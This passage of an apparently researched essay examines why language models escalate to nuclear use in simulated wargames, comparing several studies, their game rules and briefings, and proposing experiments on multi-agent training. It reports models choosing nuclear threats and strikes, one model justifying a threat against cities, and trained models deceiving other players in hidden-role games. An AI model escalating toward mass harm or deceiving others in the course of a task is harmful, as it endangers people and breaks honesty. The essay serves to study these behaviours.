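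That result comes from only one model, and in *COOPSHIFT*, post-trained models cooperated less than base models in a donation game and a public goods game. Both results could arise if models without post-training choose somewhat at random. Such a model would cooperate about half the time in a game with two options and would occasionally use the nuclear option in a wargame that has one.

A bigger problem is that the models' rankings change from one experiment to another. In Payne's experiment, Claude reached 450 or above in 86% of its games, and GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model when there was no deadline. In Chupilkin's games, Claude was the most peaceful and GPT-5 the most aggressive. When Jensen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 single questions, it never recommended nuclear use. The experiments used different model versions, which may explain some of the reversal, since Affonso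 found that cooperation shifts unpredictably between versions. But a disposition that changes this much is little help in predicting what a model will do in a new crisis.

A model doesn't always answer the same question the same way. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model's five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. In Payne's 21 games, few pairs of models played the same scenario more than once, so a single unusual choice could be mistaken for a consistent trait of the model.

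### What the models have read

Panda and Reddie argue that models learn from one-sided writing on nuclear strategy. The classic works cover threats, commitment and resolve much more than how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts rarely reach the training data. Rivera's team also suspects the training data, according to The Decoder, although team member Jacquelyn Schneider says they don't really know why models escalate.

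Some evidence suggests that models repeat what they have read. Jensen and colleagues used the same scenarios throughout and changed only the country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. League and Dawson report that in their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game.

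This explanation doesn't easily account for the differences between models, though. Developers presumably train on much of the same public writing about nuclear war, yet Sonnet kept the peace in all 20 of Chupilkin's basic games, while GPT-5 did so in only one. That writing also includes the taboo against nuclear use, which the models in the benchmark almost always respected. Panda and Reddie present their account as plausible but uncertain. A proper test would train one copy of a model on extra text about de-escalation and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then compare them in a simulated crisis.

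### What the game asks for

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected escalation but didn't find it at first. They had language models play two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In a second test, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again found ways out of the crisis. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

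Payne's rules support their suspicion. Territory went to the side that escalated further, and one side's gain was the other's loss. Conceding therefore lost territory to almost any opponent, and no settlement could leave both sides better off. Until somebody used a nuclear weapon, a threat against cities counted as only 350 in the territory calculation, so a tactical strike, which counted as 450, won more territory. Once a weapon had been used, the same threat counted as 850. The models did not see these numbers, but they could see how much territory each side held.

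The briefings also encouraged escalation. The alliance scenario included a warning that backing down would make allies defect, and one of the power-transition scenarios included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. When Claude threatened to destroy cities in that power-transition scenario, it cited this warning and its role as the aggressor in its written explanation. A model that believes such a briefing has good reason never to concede.

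Other simulations have produced less escalation. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes games that mostly ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining, and in which nuclear use was usually limited.

League and Dawson's evidence is thin. They ran each of the three tests only a few times, and Red may still have had its new weapons in the third. Their setup also differed from Payne's in both the goals and the way models made their moves, and they acknowledge they don't know which change mattered.

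Objectives don't fully explain escalation either. Chupilkin gave all four models the same rules, yet war broke out in anywhere from 0% to 95% of the basic games, depending on the model. A model that uses nuclear weapons when told only to win a border dispute also reveals something about what it is willing to do. But when the models knew when the game would end, all four went to war every time. The evidence so far suggests that a strong enough incentive can override the differences between models, and that those differences matter more when the game leaves a real choice.

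### An experiment to separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose running one fixed version of a model through one scenario while varying the two features they could not separate: whether the model has a set goal or chooses its own, and whether it picks moves from a menu or writes them freely. They estimate that testing all four combinations would take a few hundred runs. With 300 runs, half with a set goal and half without, researchers would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a 16-percentage-point difference in how often the model escalates.

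If models escalated only when given a set goal, the results of earlier experiments would reflect the experiments' rules more than the models. But testing a single model can't show how much models differ, and repeating the same scenario can't reveal a bias present in every run. League and Dawson therefore want to repeat the work with other models.

Even the full programme wouldn't show whether training models against each other teaches restraint or escalation, because all the models would already be trained before it began. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model in the same crisis before and after multi-agent training. They would also need to test a copy trained for just as long on tasks without opponents, since that kind of post-training can reduce cooperation on its own. They would have to run each type of training several times, because similar runs can end differently,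 as they did for Piche and colleagues.

The crisis would have to differ from both Payne's and Chupilkin's. Fighting should harm both sides, and there should be a settlement that both prefer to war. Victims should be able to hit back in half the games. In the other half, the model would know that its opponent could not retaliate, which would show whether it holds back from fear of retaliation or from concern for the other side. Training would have made the model more escalatory if it struck first more often than before, or responded more harshly to the same provocation.

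Comparing a model's responses before and after training also requires showing both versions the same record of earlier moves. Otherwise, the trained model might respond more harshly only because it had provoked its opponent more. *COOPSHIFT* uses this method for models trained on preferences or rewards.

No published experiment seems to have trained language models against each other and then tested whether they escalate in a simulated crisis, though some recent work covers parts of this. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* compares models before and after reinforcement learning on games with hidden roles. Training changed how the models deceived other players, but not how much. Longer training raised their win rate from 81.1% to 85.6% in the games they had trained on, but lowered it from 54.4% to 44.7% in unfamiliar games. Behaviour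 learned in training games therefore might not carry over to a crisis.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hypotheses about how agents' diplomatic messages change during multi-agent training. One is that agents increasingly build alliances by presenting others as a common enemy. Another is that they propose more formal non-aggression pacts, with clear consequences for breaking them. Both could be true of the same agents, and messages alone would not show whether the agents kept those pacts when they could gain by attacking.
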